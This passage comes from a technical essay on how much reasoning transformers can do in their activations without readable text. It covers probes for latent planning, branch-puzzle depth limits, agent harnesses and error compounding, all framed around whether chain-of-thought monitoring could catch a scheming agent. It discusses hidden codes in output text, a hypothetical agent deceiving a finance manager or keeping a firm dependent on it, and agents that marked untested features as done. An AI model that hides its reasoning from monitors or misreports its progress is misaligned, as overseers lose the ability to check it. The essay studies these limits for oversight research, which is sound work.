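| Unreadable memory kept between calls | None in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | Continue from one call to the next |

A recurrent block passes its activations from one token to the next within the same layer. With 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, an unreadable path could take 32,794 steps up or along, where a transformer allows 26 steps up. Continuous thoughts are vectors that the model feeds back into its first layer in place of tokens. (Looped transformers, which run some layers several times before emitting a token, lengthen the path too.)

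A plan file also keeps memory between calls, but it doesn't increase the opaque serial depth because people can read it. If a scaffold saved activations between calls instead, the agent would belong in the last row of the table. A conclusion from week 1 could then feed into unreadable reasoning in week 2, and so on through week 12.

None of these bounds measures how well a model reasons without text. In a typical layer of Gemma 3 1B, 68 of the 169 steps come from four rescaling operations, which mainly keep the numbers in a workable range. The bounds also depend on the choice of circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that derives a bound from a model's code, and for the Gemma 3 family its bounds were 27% to 29% higher than those they had derived by hand.

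They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model, which has 91 billion weights with 11 billion active for any one token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth, although the one they tested also had fewer layers than Gemma, 28 compared with 48. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same program on the next generation of Gemma and got the opposite order, with 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. This difference does not establish that the smaller model can reason further in its activations.

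A bound of several thousand steps may not restrict planning much. Nobody knows how many additions and multiplications it takes to draw one conclusion about a software project, and only experiments on trained models can show how far ahead they plan within a single forward pass.

### What a transformer gains by writing

Complexity theorists have also studied this limit by fixing the number of layers, letting the input grow, and asking which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights. If it must answer without first writing out intermediate steps, the standard results confine it to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that take any number of inputs, including majority-vote gates. Adding up a long column of numbers is in this class. Working out the order of five cups after a long series of shuffles is probably not, and *Let Me Think!*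 (2025) gives similar evidence about deciding whether a route connects two points on a map. Neither problem has been proven to lie outside TC⁰, because it is still an open question whether TC⁰ is any smaller than P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026).

How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. For an input of *n* tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that about log *n* written steps add at most a little power. About *n* steps are enough to simulate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states, including one that tracks the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Their proofs of what transformers can do rely on slightly modified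 versions of attention and rescaling, and they noted that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed how the gain comes about with a construction in which each written token records the output of one gate of a circuit. The next forward pass looks up the next gate's two inputs among the earlier values and writes that gate's output, so *T* tokens can simulate a circuit with *T* gates. Writing a result down makes it available at the first layer, so the next step can use all of the model's layers. Li and colleagues argued that this explains why Wei and colleagues got no benefit from rows of dots, which add forward passes but carry no result back to the first layer.

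The same paper shows why a very short chain of thought hardly helps. A chain of log₂ *n* yes-or-no tokens has only *n* possible contents. A fixed-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, so the model gains nothing from writing the chain out. Text becomes necessary only when there are too many possible intermediate results to check at once.

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. One task was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, much like the cups. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, while those with a chain of thought did well. To check whether the written steps helped only by giving a model more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back as input. These models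 also failed. On addition with remainders, which a parallel circuit can do easily, shallow models did well without reading anything back, as long as the inputs weren't too long. The researchers counted a chain of thought as correct only if the model predicted every token in it correctly, which is slightly stricter than checking the final answer.

So if the usual conjectures hold, a transformer needs text for some tasks. But the theorems concern the hardest cases of each problem as inputs grow without limit, and Kolaitis and Sengupta say a central challenge is to connect them to the behaviour of trained models. The theorems also don't show whether planning a project is one of these tasks.

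### Whether planning needs a long chain of steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this connection through a theorem about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. For the billing project, the model would include the possible states of the work, such as "test records loaded, 9 invoices differ". The agent picks an action in each state, and chance determines the next state and the reward or penalty. A solution gives the best action in every state.

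Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that solving these processes is P-complete. This means the problem is in P, and a highly parallel method for it would yield one for every other problem in P. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) point out in *Limits to Parallel Computation* that algorithm designers have failed to find such a method for any P-complete problem. If none exists, a shallow network can't compute the best plan in one pass once the problem is large enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues inferred that such a network would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

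However, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the problem can be solved very fast in parallel when the outcome of every action is certain. Finding a route is a simpler problem that shows why. A program can first work out which places are two moves apart, then combine pairs of those routes to cover four moves, then eight. Ten rounds cover 1,024 moves. Each round compares a huge number of routes at the same time, so the method needs a very wide network but not a very deep one. A plan can therefore reach far into the future without a long chain of reasoning. The billing schedule is largely this kind of problem, because most of its steps have a known order and length.

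The theorem is also about finding the best possible plan, which most projects don't need. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that the problem gets much harder when the planner sees only part of the situation, as it usually does in a real firm. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues later settled a question left open in 1987, about a planner whose horizon is given as a binary number, so a few digits can specify a very distant date. Finding the best plan can then take exponential time, which is too long even for a chain of thought of polynomial length. An agent won't find the best plan for large problems like these, whether or not it reasons in text. It will settle for a decent one, and the theorems don't determine how much depth a decent plan requires.

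Training also provides shortcuts. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues observe that learning a function is largely discovering that a problem needs less computation than a naive method would use, although for any given task the shortcuts run out at some point. A model that has read thousands of project plans can recall that firms run old and new systems side by side before they switch, so it doesn't have to derive this from the consequences of switching too early.

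The argument that long reasoning must pass through text is therefore weak for familiar projects with predictable steps, which make up much of the work firms want from agents. It is stronger for plans where each step depends on how other people responded to the last one and the model has no pattern to copy. Deceiving a watchful finance manager is closer to this second kind, though novels and court records contain plenty of patterns for it.

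### What a hard task forces into the text

Even when a task requires written reasoning, the model only has to write the part that later steps build on. Within a forward pass, the billing agent might choose a format for the discount rules that only it can maintain. It could then write several pages of sound reasoning about mid-month discounts, all needed for the job, without mentioning why it chose that format.

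A hidden plan that needs many steps is harder to carry out. At each token, the model could do a little unstated reasoning about how to make the firm dependent on it. Later tokens can use those results through the cache, but only in higher layers, so the chain of reasoning ends after 26 layers. Ten thousand tokens about invoices would let the model do much more hidden reasoning in parallel, but almost no more steps in sequence. To continue the plan further, the model would have to write its results into the visible text, either openly or in coded form.

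The text a model writes can also hold a hidden code. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, or 2¹⁸, so a single token can carry up to 18 bits, and a choice between two synonyms carries one. The loan agents trained by Farquhar and colleagues learned such a code, though only for a single fact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can in principle reason through messages that no one can detect, and expect that training a model specifically to do this would eventually work. Given the transformer's architecture, a model pursuing a long scheme must therefore either write its reasoning in plain words or have learned a code good enough to reason in.

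### Who decides what counts as readable

All of these depth figures assume that people can read the tokens. The mathematics doesn't establish this, because whoever applies the definition decides in advance which points are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to justify that choice. One is to test whether people, or other models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's computation from what appears at a given point. The other is to examine how training shaped what appears there. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people is probably readable, but less reliably so if later training rewarded the text only for being useful to the model. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which grew out of a Redwood Research blog post, proposes criteria that people can apply before training begins.

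The choice of what counts as readable can matter more than anything else in the calculation. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a whole block of tokens at once and revises it up to 48 times, passing the draft and a vector for each position from one revision to the next. The bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016 (28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model) if this information counts as unreadable, and 23,571 (1.1 times) if it counts as readable.

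Engels and colleagues tested which figure was more reasonable. They cut each vector down to the few tokens it favoured most, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. When they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, most of these matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the finished text. These results support the lower figure for DiffusionGemma. They warned that other designs, or extensive training on outcomes alone, might make such vectors much more opaque.

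A reader can also see a result without seeing the reasoning behind it. If a draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", the reader can tell that the model revised its answer but not why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an ordinary chain of thought better in this respect because it imitates written human reasoning and therefore often gives the reasons too.

The bound also depends on which texts people keep. The figure of 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B assumes that they can read every token of the chain of thought. If the scaffold saves only the plan file at the end of each call and discards the chain of thought, people can read only the successive versions of the file, with a whole call of unreadable reasoning between them. With 5,000 tokens in a call, the bound rises to about 22 million steps.

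## How far ahead models plan in their activations

A forward pass in Gemma 3 1B can take at most 4,490 steps, whatever weights the model has. Researchers have two ways to study how many of those steps a trained model uses for planning. Some search a model's activations for traces of text it hasn't written yet. Others give the model a problem that takes several steps, let it write only the answer, and increase the number of steps until it fails.

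### Forecasting the rest of a chain of thought

If the billing agent had settled on week 11 before it wrote the first word of its reasoning, its activations at that word should contain some trace of the choice. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces with probes, which are small predictors that take a model's activations as input. They trained probes on one token and one layer at a time to predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens, and the total length of the chain of thought.

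The researchers used twelve tasks, each with a fixed set of possible answers. In Parity, the model has to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it gets a list of one-way links that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and has to determine whether two points lie on the same loop. The other tasks included school mathematics, logic puzzles and tests of general knowledge. The researchers tested two models: Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model used about a tenth as much text to reason, and they treated it as an upper bound on how much planning to expect.

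On Parity, with one digit left to count, the probe for the smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. Once the model had counted that digit, the probability rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The whole sequence was in the input from the start, so a model that computed just one digit ahead would already have had the answer. On Cycle, the answer became readable only after the chain of thought had traced a complete path or loop. Xu, Yu and colleagues call this a "myopic horizon".

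The forecasts of later tokens also lost accuracy quickly. With five guesses per token, the probes for the smaller model were right more than half the time for the next two tokens, and generally did worse for tokens further ahead. Their accuracy fell less on tasks like Parity, where the chain of thought follows a regular pattern. Forecasts of the total length were mostly poor. They worked for Parity because the model can see how long the sequence is, and a longer sequence takes longer to count. They failed for Cycle, where the amount of reasoning depends on the distance between the two points.

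On easy questions testing common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probes could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of the chain of thought. To check whether this reflected a plan, the researchers compared these early forecasts with the answers Qwen3-32B gave with its written reasoning turned off. On almost every task the direct answers were more accurate than the forecasts, and answers after a chain of thought were usually more accurate still. The researchers concluded that the model starts with a rough gist, based on recognising a familiar pattern, before it has worked the problem through.

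Sometimes, though, the gist is enough for the model to answer. When a probe made a high-confidence prediction within the first five tokens, Xu, Yu and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B and made it answer immediately. The model skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The model evidently didn't need its chain of thought for the skipped questions, so premise 2 of the argument for externalized planning, that the model has to write down the far-reaching part of its plan, cannot apply to reasoning this easy.

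A probe's failure to find a plan is weak evidence that there isn't one, because the model might spread the plan over the activations of many tokens or store it in a form that a small predictor can't decode. The Parity result is more convincing than most such failures because the same method easily reads the answer one digit later. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) instead measured mutual information, which is how much one set of activations reveals about another, and also found plans tied mainly to the next few tokens. But on a path-finding task, the activations from before the first output held more information about the second stop on the route than about the first, so the model had done some work on a later step before the earlier one.

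### Finding a route without writing it down

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested what models can do instead of reading their activations. Their puzzle has a starting point with several branches of equal length. The model receives the separate links and the end point it should reach, and has to name the first stop on the way there:

```
start - 4 - 9 - 2
start - 7 - 1 - 6
start - 3 - 8 - 5        target: 5        answer: 3
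```

Nothing near the start distinguishes one branch from another, so the model has to trace the links back from the target or follow the branches outward until one reaches it. The tests start with branches of length three, because with length two the model could just name the stop next to the target. In the billing example, the equivalent task would be to ask which of five jobs to begin today so that the switch can happen in week 11, when the job descriptions contain no hint of the answer.

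The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and scored only its final answer. This makes learning hard because a model that can trace the links only part of the way back still has to guess the first stop, and it gets no credit for the links it traced. Each model had to answer in one forward pass, so the researchers switched off GPT-5.4's written reasoning. They could not train GPT-5.4, so they put solved examples in its prompt instead.

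| Model | Longest branch solved | Length at which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained further on the puzzle | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained further on the puzzle | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, trained further on the puzzle | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 | 8 |

"Solved" is used generously here to mean that the model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches between two and ten. Even by this standard, Qwen2.5-7B couldn't solve puzzles with longer branches than the small transformer could, despite having more than 4,000 times as many weights. Its size did help it handle more branches, since it could solve puzzles with ten branches of length three and the small model couldn't. Giving the small transformer more layers didn't help it get past length three either. Large models failed on a puzzle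 of only 13 points if the branches were long, but easily solved bigger puzzles with short branches.

The models had more trouble finding a strategy than carrying it out. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained language models directly on branches of length six, seven or eight, the models did no better than guessing. Yet models trained on shorter branches could solve longer ones without further training, and the best of them reached length eight. They had learned a general procedure and could run it for more steps than they had practised. When Qwen2.5-7B went wrong on longer branches, 95% of its wrong answers were stops on the correct branch, because it had started back from the target but not gone far enough.

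The same task was easy for models that wrote out the route backwards, which learned to solve branches of length twenty within 20 training updates. The researchers then taught the small transformer to solve the task without writing by gradually removing the written steps, but this worked only for two branches of length six or less.

They concluded that models may have to write down strategies that need many coordinated steps, unless they are taught to do the steps in their activations. This supports premise 2, but the training conditions were unusually severe. In an earlier experiment that the paper discusses, Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long problems, and these models looked ahead at least fifteen steps in one forward pass. A model that first learns to trace two links can extend the method to three, then four. Ordinary training data is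 probably more like that mixture than like puzzles of one fixed length. GPT-5.4 presumably learned from problems of every length and still stopped at seven, though it may have seen few puzzles like this one.

Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it works backwards along the route, one link at a time. The doubling method would need far fewer layers for a long route, but the model apparently did not learn it in training. These models therefore perform well below what their architecture allows, and they could plan further ahead without any change in design.

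### What models can solve when they answer at once

The test of GPT-5.4 measured its no-CoT capability, which is what a model can solve without first writing out its reasoning. Testers switch off the model's reasoning mode, ask for only the answer, and compare the score with the same model's score when it reasons in text. The cleanest tests have single-token answers, so the model has to do all the work in one forward pass.

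On the branch puzzle, with no examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B reached length three, GPT-4o four and GPT-5.4 five. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the GPT-5.4 version from March 2026, so 19 months of progress added one step. Xu, Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B answered Parity and Cycle at close to chance without a chain of thought, and that written reasoning substantially raised its scores on most of their other tasks too.

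No-CoT capability varies by subject, which a single score can obscure. Without writing out any steps, the billing agent could probably recall that firms run old and new systems side by side, but it might well fail to work out which of five unfamiliar jobs has to come first. A high score on familiar questions may reflect recall more than long reasoning, which is why the branch puzzle's arbitrary labels are useful.

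The published levels are also lower bounds. GPT-5.4 went from five steps to seven after seeing some solved examples, and further training on the puzzle might take it higher. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis think a large jump is unlikely, because prompting and training reached similar depths in the models they could train. But training can raise no-CoT capability in general, so a developer who relies on the limit has to measure it again for every new model.

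A test like this also lets the model use its whole forward pass on the puzzle. An agent with a hidden scheme would have to work on it while writing sensible text about invoices, which might leave less computation for the scheme.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best evidence that models plan ahead comes from rhyming poetry. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings.

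Changing these representations changed what the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted the representation of either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

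Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, pointed out that this evidence came from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, which outsiders can't inspect. They ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they took the average difference between its activations for lines with each rhyme and added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed toward words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The middle of the line had again changed to suit the ending. They found such effects across the models, including the smallest, and called implicit planning a universal mechanism.

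*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning, in which a representation in the activations must cause both the later word and the model's preparation for it. In the simplest example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must write "an" before it can write "accountant". Qwen3-14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a". Suppressing the representation of the planned word made the larger models choose "an" less often.

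When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme in the activations at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger Qwen3 models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The change also altered words in the middle of the second line, but these did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had. They concluded that planning several tokens ahead is rare, even in the 14B model. Their automatic search caught only some of the rhyme representations, so they may have missed some planning.

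Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, offer a partial explanation for the disagreement. A model can rhyme without planning if, at the end of the second line, it uses attention to retrieve information from the last word of the first. Changing the activations at that word then changes what the model retrieves. Maar and colleagues often made their changes there. This could explain the new rhymes, but not why the words before them also changed.

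To separate planning from looking back, Ma and Rui examined the line break, which comes on average eight tokens before the rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme far better than chance. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, though this figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% interval 48% to 78%). The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, so these two models made hardly any use of the rhyme information at the line break.

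The result is a warning against treating a successful probe as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give an even clearer example, in which a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the future tokens, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them.

Evidence of planning extends less far ahead in ordinary text than in verse. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on how common each word is. The signals those probes pick up at shorter distances may not be planning. Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed two explanations for these signals. A model might do extra work at one token only to help with later ones, which they called pre-caching, or its work for the next token might happen to be useful later, which they called breadcrumbs. According to *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026),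 Wu and colleagues found pre-caching in Pythia, a family of research models, and more of it in the larger ones.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested whether pre-caching, or storing information for later use, explains why probes can predict later tokens from a model's activations. In Gemma 2, at distances of up to five tokens, features stored for later contributed less to these predictions than features used for the next token. A model may still pre-cache information, even if most of what a probe can predict a few words ahead comes from the ordinary continuity of text.

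### From a rhyme to a twelve-week project

A plan for a rhyme is one word, which the model picks from a small set and keeps for about eight tokens. The billing plan has to put many steps in order, allow for what the finance manager might do, and last through hundreds of calls. Nobody has shown a model making such a plan in its activations, and the rhyme experiments give little reason to think one could. The branch puzzle is closer to the billing plan because each step depends on the one before, but the models in that experiment reached seven or eight steps at most.

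Xu, Jettkant and Ruis designed the puzzle so that no hint would shorten the search. Real projects could be easier in this respect, since a list of jobs in a billing project, for example, contains many hints. Xu and colleagues leave open whether their limit holds for tasks such as writing code or proving theorems.

A hidden aim may also require much less reasoning than a hidden plan. The word "rabbit" in Claude's activations changed a whole line without any long chain of reasoning. An aim such as keeping the firm dependent on the agent could conceivably bias small choices in the same way, so limiting the number of reasoning steps gives little protection against it.

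Finding such an aim would take different experiments. The rhyme studies worked because the researchers knew which word to look for and where it would appear, but Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal might never produce a single token that reveals it. They suggest starting from a larger action, such as a recommendation the model made, and tracing its causes back through the activations, which few researchers have tried.

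## How well agents perform when the plan is written down

Today's models show little sign of holding a twelve-week plan in their activations, so developers who want an agent to do a job that long have to keep the plan elsewhere, and most keep it in files. Premise 1 of the argument is that calls that each settle a local step can together carry out a long task. This depends on how reliably one call can continue from what another wrote. Premise 4 is that such agents are competitive, which also depends on the resources the writing uses and on how much better an agent does when it can carry forward something other than readable text.

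### The loop of a long-running agent

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. (A harness is another word for a scaffold.) In Anthropic's solution, an "initializer agent" runs once and turns the request into a set of files. A "coding agent" then runs repeatedly, each time making some progress and leaving the files in order for the next run.

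A talk at the 2026 AI Engineer conference described these files. If the request is for a copy of the office chat program Slack, for example, the initializer writes a list of the features it needs, a progress file and a start-up script. It also creates a Git repository, which keeps every saved version of the code. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because Anthropic's team found its models less likely to overwrite it.

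In the billing agent's loop, this would add a test to every step. Each step in the plan file would start out marked as not yet working, and the agent would mark it as working only after a test passed. The agent would then note its progress and save the code. After that, the scaffold would clear the context or replace it with a summary, and start the next call.

Much of this responds to failures that *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes. In later calls, agents saw how much was finished and declared the whole project done. Agents also marked features as done without testing them end to end. Doing one step per call deals with the first problem, and the flags help with the second. For the third, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software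 Development*, the agent got a tool that operates a web browser so it could test the program as a user would.

Developers change the loop as models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early when it sensed it was nearing its context limit, so the engineers had the scaffold clear the context. They now cite this as a fix that can become outdated as models improve. InfoQ (2026) describes a later scaffold that gives planning, building and evaluation to separate agents, with people calibrating the evaluator at the start. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of the basic loop in an evening with a short script and a JSON file.

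Premise 4 is easiest to defend for the plan file itself. Developers adopted it because agents without one lost track of the work, and they would have reason to keep it even if nobody cared about oversight.

### How errors add up

An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*ⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps *H* that the agent can complete with a chosen probability of success *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

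$$H_s(p)=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will probably fail at a hundred-step job, and a firm that wants to be 95% sure of the result can give it jobs of only five steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows jobs about ten times as long. The difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy barely shows on a test of short questions, but it matters a great deal on a long job.

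The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, and that a single error ruins the job. Sinha and colleagues use it for intuition and don't claim that real agents behave this way. Testing alone can make much longer jobs feasible. Suppose the billing agent gets 99% of steps right, a test catches nine out of ten of its mistakes, and the agent redoes a step until it passes. Of every 1,000 first attempts, 990 are correct and only one of the 10 wrong ones passes, so about 99.9% of the steps that pass are correct. This raises the number of steps the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success from 69 to 687, even though it is no more accurate on each attempt.

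A lack of independence can also hurt performance. One mistake may make the next more likely, and a test may miss the same kind of mistake every time.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models follow a plan they are given. Each model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary provided the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

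Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time, but when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the job went on, although the formula assumes it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the record's length does some harm. Each increase in the share of wrong answers lowered accuracy further. Length did little harm to very large models, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. The researchers call this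 effect of past errors "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes by making more of them.

Two remedies worked. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models that didn't reason in writing, removing the earlier turns from the input reduced the effect more than asking them to check their own answers did. A scaffold does something close to removing the earlier turns when it starts each call from a plan file. The new call's input doesn't contain a long record of errors, although it still includes any wrong total that the last call wrote down.

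Written reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably handle four words at once, while its reasoning version, R1, handled more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 words and GPT-5 reached 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model could in theory add the numbers in parallel, so the task is an imperfect test of long chains of dependent steps. The experiment also leaves out the many possible actions, and often several good plans, that agents have in real projects.

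### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided a long context by giving each call a single step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

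Each call gave the model the rules, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no separate reasoning before it answers. They estimated that a larger reasoning model would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if it never made a mistake.

Since even one mistake in a thousand would be ruinous over a million moves, several calls voted on each one. The scaffold kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

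$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With *p* at 99.9% and *k* at 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The system used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without error.

Voting works this well only because the steps are so small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each move right 99% of the time, it would almost never get all of them right, and the expected cost would rise more than ten-thousandfold by the researchers' formula. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally on their task, where each vote covered a whole turn's work.

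The formula also assumes that calls make mistakes independently. At move 10,241 they didn't, and the vote took 18 rounds. The input listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but calls repeatedly read one list backwards and mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk. To reduce such shared mistakes, the scaffold discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs of confusion. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong.

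Every call also included a rule for choosing the move. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the rule was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. This rule is a complete plan for the puzzle, so following it requires neither information about the goal nor looking ahead. A few lines of ordinary code could carry it out.

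Meyerson and colleagues made this choice to separate "execution" from "insights", and they say models often propose the same rule when they aren't given one. Their result is strong evidence for the part of premise 1 that concerns carrying out a plan. If someone can divide a job into steps that a model usually gets right, and can compare the answers, even a weak model can do very long jobs. The result provides no evidence that short calls can discover the division. The researchers did try this on a small scale with long multiplication, where agents split each problem into two simpler ones and voted on the split. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a textbook method for splitting up the problem, unlike deciding how a particular firm should replace its billing software.

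### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, requires an agent to come up with its own plan. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a few controls, and the player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what the goal is. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan routes that let the ghosts hold switches open. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones, so memory is important.

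Agents score higher when they finish a level in fewer actions. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people typically need scores 0.25.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's "opaque reasoning state" between requests and shortens long conversations with OpenAI's own method, compaction. Neither harness gives the model tools for running code. The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

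| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The better results also cost less at every effort level. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort level under both arrangements, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. If that difference came from letting the agent keep something that people can't read, it would be strong evidence against premise 4.

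### What the agent kept between calls

OpenAI had investigated the same problem two months earlier, because its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces this to two features of ARC Prize's official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

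OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same.

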